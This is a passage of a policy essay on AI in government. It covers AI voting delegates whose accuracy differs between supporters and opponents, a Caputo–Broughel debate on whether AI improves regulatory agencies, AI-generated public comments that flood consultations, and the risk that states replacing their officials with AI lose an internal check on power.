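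AI delegates that vote on people's behalf can reverse the result if they are more accurate for one side than the other. In a hypothetical country, 55 percent of people support a higher tax on AI profits and 45 percent oppose it. The delegates vote as people would want 69 percent of the time for supporters and 76 percent of the time for opponents. Supporters' delegates then cast 38.0 percent of all votes in favour, and opponents' delegates mistakenly add 10.8 percent, so the tax fails with 48.8 percent. If the delegates were 69 percent accurate for everyone, it would pass with 51.9 percent.

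Users could correct their delegates before each vote, but that takes the attention delegates are supposed to save. People also change their minds in discussion, as many did with the Habermas Machine, and they lose that chance when a delegate deliberates for them. The case for delegates is stronger when a person, such as a tenant answering a consultation on rents, has a clear interest and little time.

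### Whether AI would improve agencies or only make them busier

In August 2026 the online magazine Pax Machina published an exchange about whether AI would improve government. Nicholas Caputo, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, had argued there that bureaucracy would survive powerful AI and might grow with it. He expected AI to help agencies perceive, reason, decide and remember.

Caputo (2026) writes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that since 1887 Congress has created expert agencies to govern new technologies, beginning with the railways. The more expert an agency is, the harder it is for courts, Congress and citizens to understand its decisions. The law has responded by requiring records, reasons and procedures, which have piled up until they are themselves hard to follow. For example, the government recently took three years to change one number, the limit on fine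 particles in the air. It processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction that was meant to be a concise statement.

Caputo thinks AI could ease this problem by helping agencies work through claims and comments, and by helping judges, legislators and citizens question the agencies' reasoning. He proposes three changes to the law. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system's purpose, tests and versions. An update that in effect changed a rule would need a new public procedure. Judges would defer to agencies for properly auditing their AI, rather than for their expertise.

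Broughel (2026), an economist who has worked at several free-market institutes, replies in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that Caputo explains how agencies could produce more but not what officials want to produce. He argues that an agency's published reasons for a decision are often not its actual reasons, so AI may only write better justifications for choices that officials have already made.

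Broughel's main example is public comments. Writing a detailed comment used to take a lot of effort, so it showed that the sender had something at stake and probably knew something about the subject. In a survey by the Government Accountability Office, almost all of 52 programme offices said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in their rules. With AI, people can produce expert-sounding comments with almost no effort. Broughel compares this to the economist George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which buyers who cannot recognise a good car will not pay extra for one, so owners of good cars stop selling.

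In a hypothetical example, an agency receives 100 detailed comments on a proposed rule and reads them all, finding new information in 20. Then 1,900 AI-generated comments arrive that look just as expert but contain nothing new, and the useful share falls from 20 percent to 1 percent. The agency starts to skim, so a small manufacturer who would have paid an engineer $5,000 to explain a flaw in the rule decides not to.

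Caputo replied in a short note above Broughel's essay. He accepted that agencies might only pretend to be open and that legal reforms were probably necessary. But he thought AI could also improve incentives by letting Congress, courts and the public examine decisions directly.

Broughel's argument is stronger for current practice. The Department of Transportation wanted rules that were good enough and written quickly, and no tool makes an official want better ones. Caputo's reply depends on overseers who want to look, and a congressional majority may not want to embarrass a president of its own party. Courts have less choice because they must decide the cases people bring. The Accountability Office could test Broughel's prediction by repeating its survey in a few years to see whether comments still change rules.

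### Delay that comes from conflict

Many rules take years because people disagree about them, as in carmakers' long fight against the airbag. Campaigners also use delay as a tactic. According to AEI's *Rituals over Results*, the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund, an environmental law group, claimed 77 legal accomplishments for 1971 to 1973, and about 70 of them were efforts to block government actions or influence public proceedings. Some of this delay may have been justified because the actions deserved to fail.

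Mediation may still help with conflicts that stem partly from misunderstanding. Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper describes how American patients, doctors and advocates took 20 years to agree on a new way to allocate donated kidneys. An AI mediator could have summarised each round of comments in minutes, but the participants would still have had to decide whether old or young patients should wait longer. The unchanged views on Brexit suggest that mediation helps least when people have settled positions.

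### Lobbyists with the same tools

Companies that oppose a rule can use AI to write longer comments, commission more analysis and prepare more lawsuits. Suppose this lengthens consultation in the invented example from 6 months to 9, and litigation and the political decision from 12 to 18. With fast drafting, the rule then takes 28.8 months, and the speedup falls from 1.8-fold to 1.25-fold. If those two stages grow by 90 percent, fast drafting saves no time.

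Defenders of the tools can answer that large companies already dominated consultations when good comments were expensive to write, and that AI gives a tenants' group some of the same ability to produce them. Broughel agrees that AI changes who can afford to flood an agency with material. But flooding was possible without modern AI. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 plan to repeal net neutrality rules were fake. An agency could check that each commenter is a real person, though this would not reveal whether a company had paid for the text.

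### Governments that need fewer officials

AI that speeds up government may also weaken the implicit influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because an agency that uses software to draft rules and read public comments needs fewer people who could object. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that legitimate administration depends on officials who can make moral judgements, both to carry out laws and to keep the state stable over the long term.

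The American government is reducing its expert staff while adopting AI. Its April 2026 inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI, 1,818 of them in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Caputo adds that the government has planned large staff cuts and made it easier to dismiss some career officials. If an AI system later fails or its supplier raises the price, an agency that has lost its experts cannot easily resume the work itself.

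Refusing AI also has drawbacks. *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the American government is falling behind companies in using AI, which would make regulators less able to supervise those companies. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that advanced AI could let a state watch and control its citizens too closely, or leave it so weak beside companies with better AI that people stop accepting its authority.

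A state that no longer needs its officials is most dangerous where citizens cannot vote the government out. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, a newsletter essay, explains that dictators have always needed police, censors and clerks, who may leak, shirk or rebel, and that AI could watch or replace them. The United Arab Emirates wants AI to help write its laws, and its prime minister announced in 2026 that AI agents would run half of federal government operations within two years.

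The essay expresses doubt that such a state would be safe for its ruler, who would still depend on the engineers running its systems. It also describes how officials can resist while a government needs them. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and favouritism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it was watching. Those officials were protecting corruption, but officials who refuse an unjust order rely on the same power. A government that had replaced its officials with software would face neither kind of resistance.
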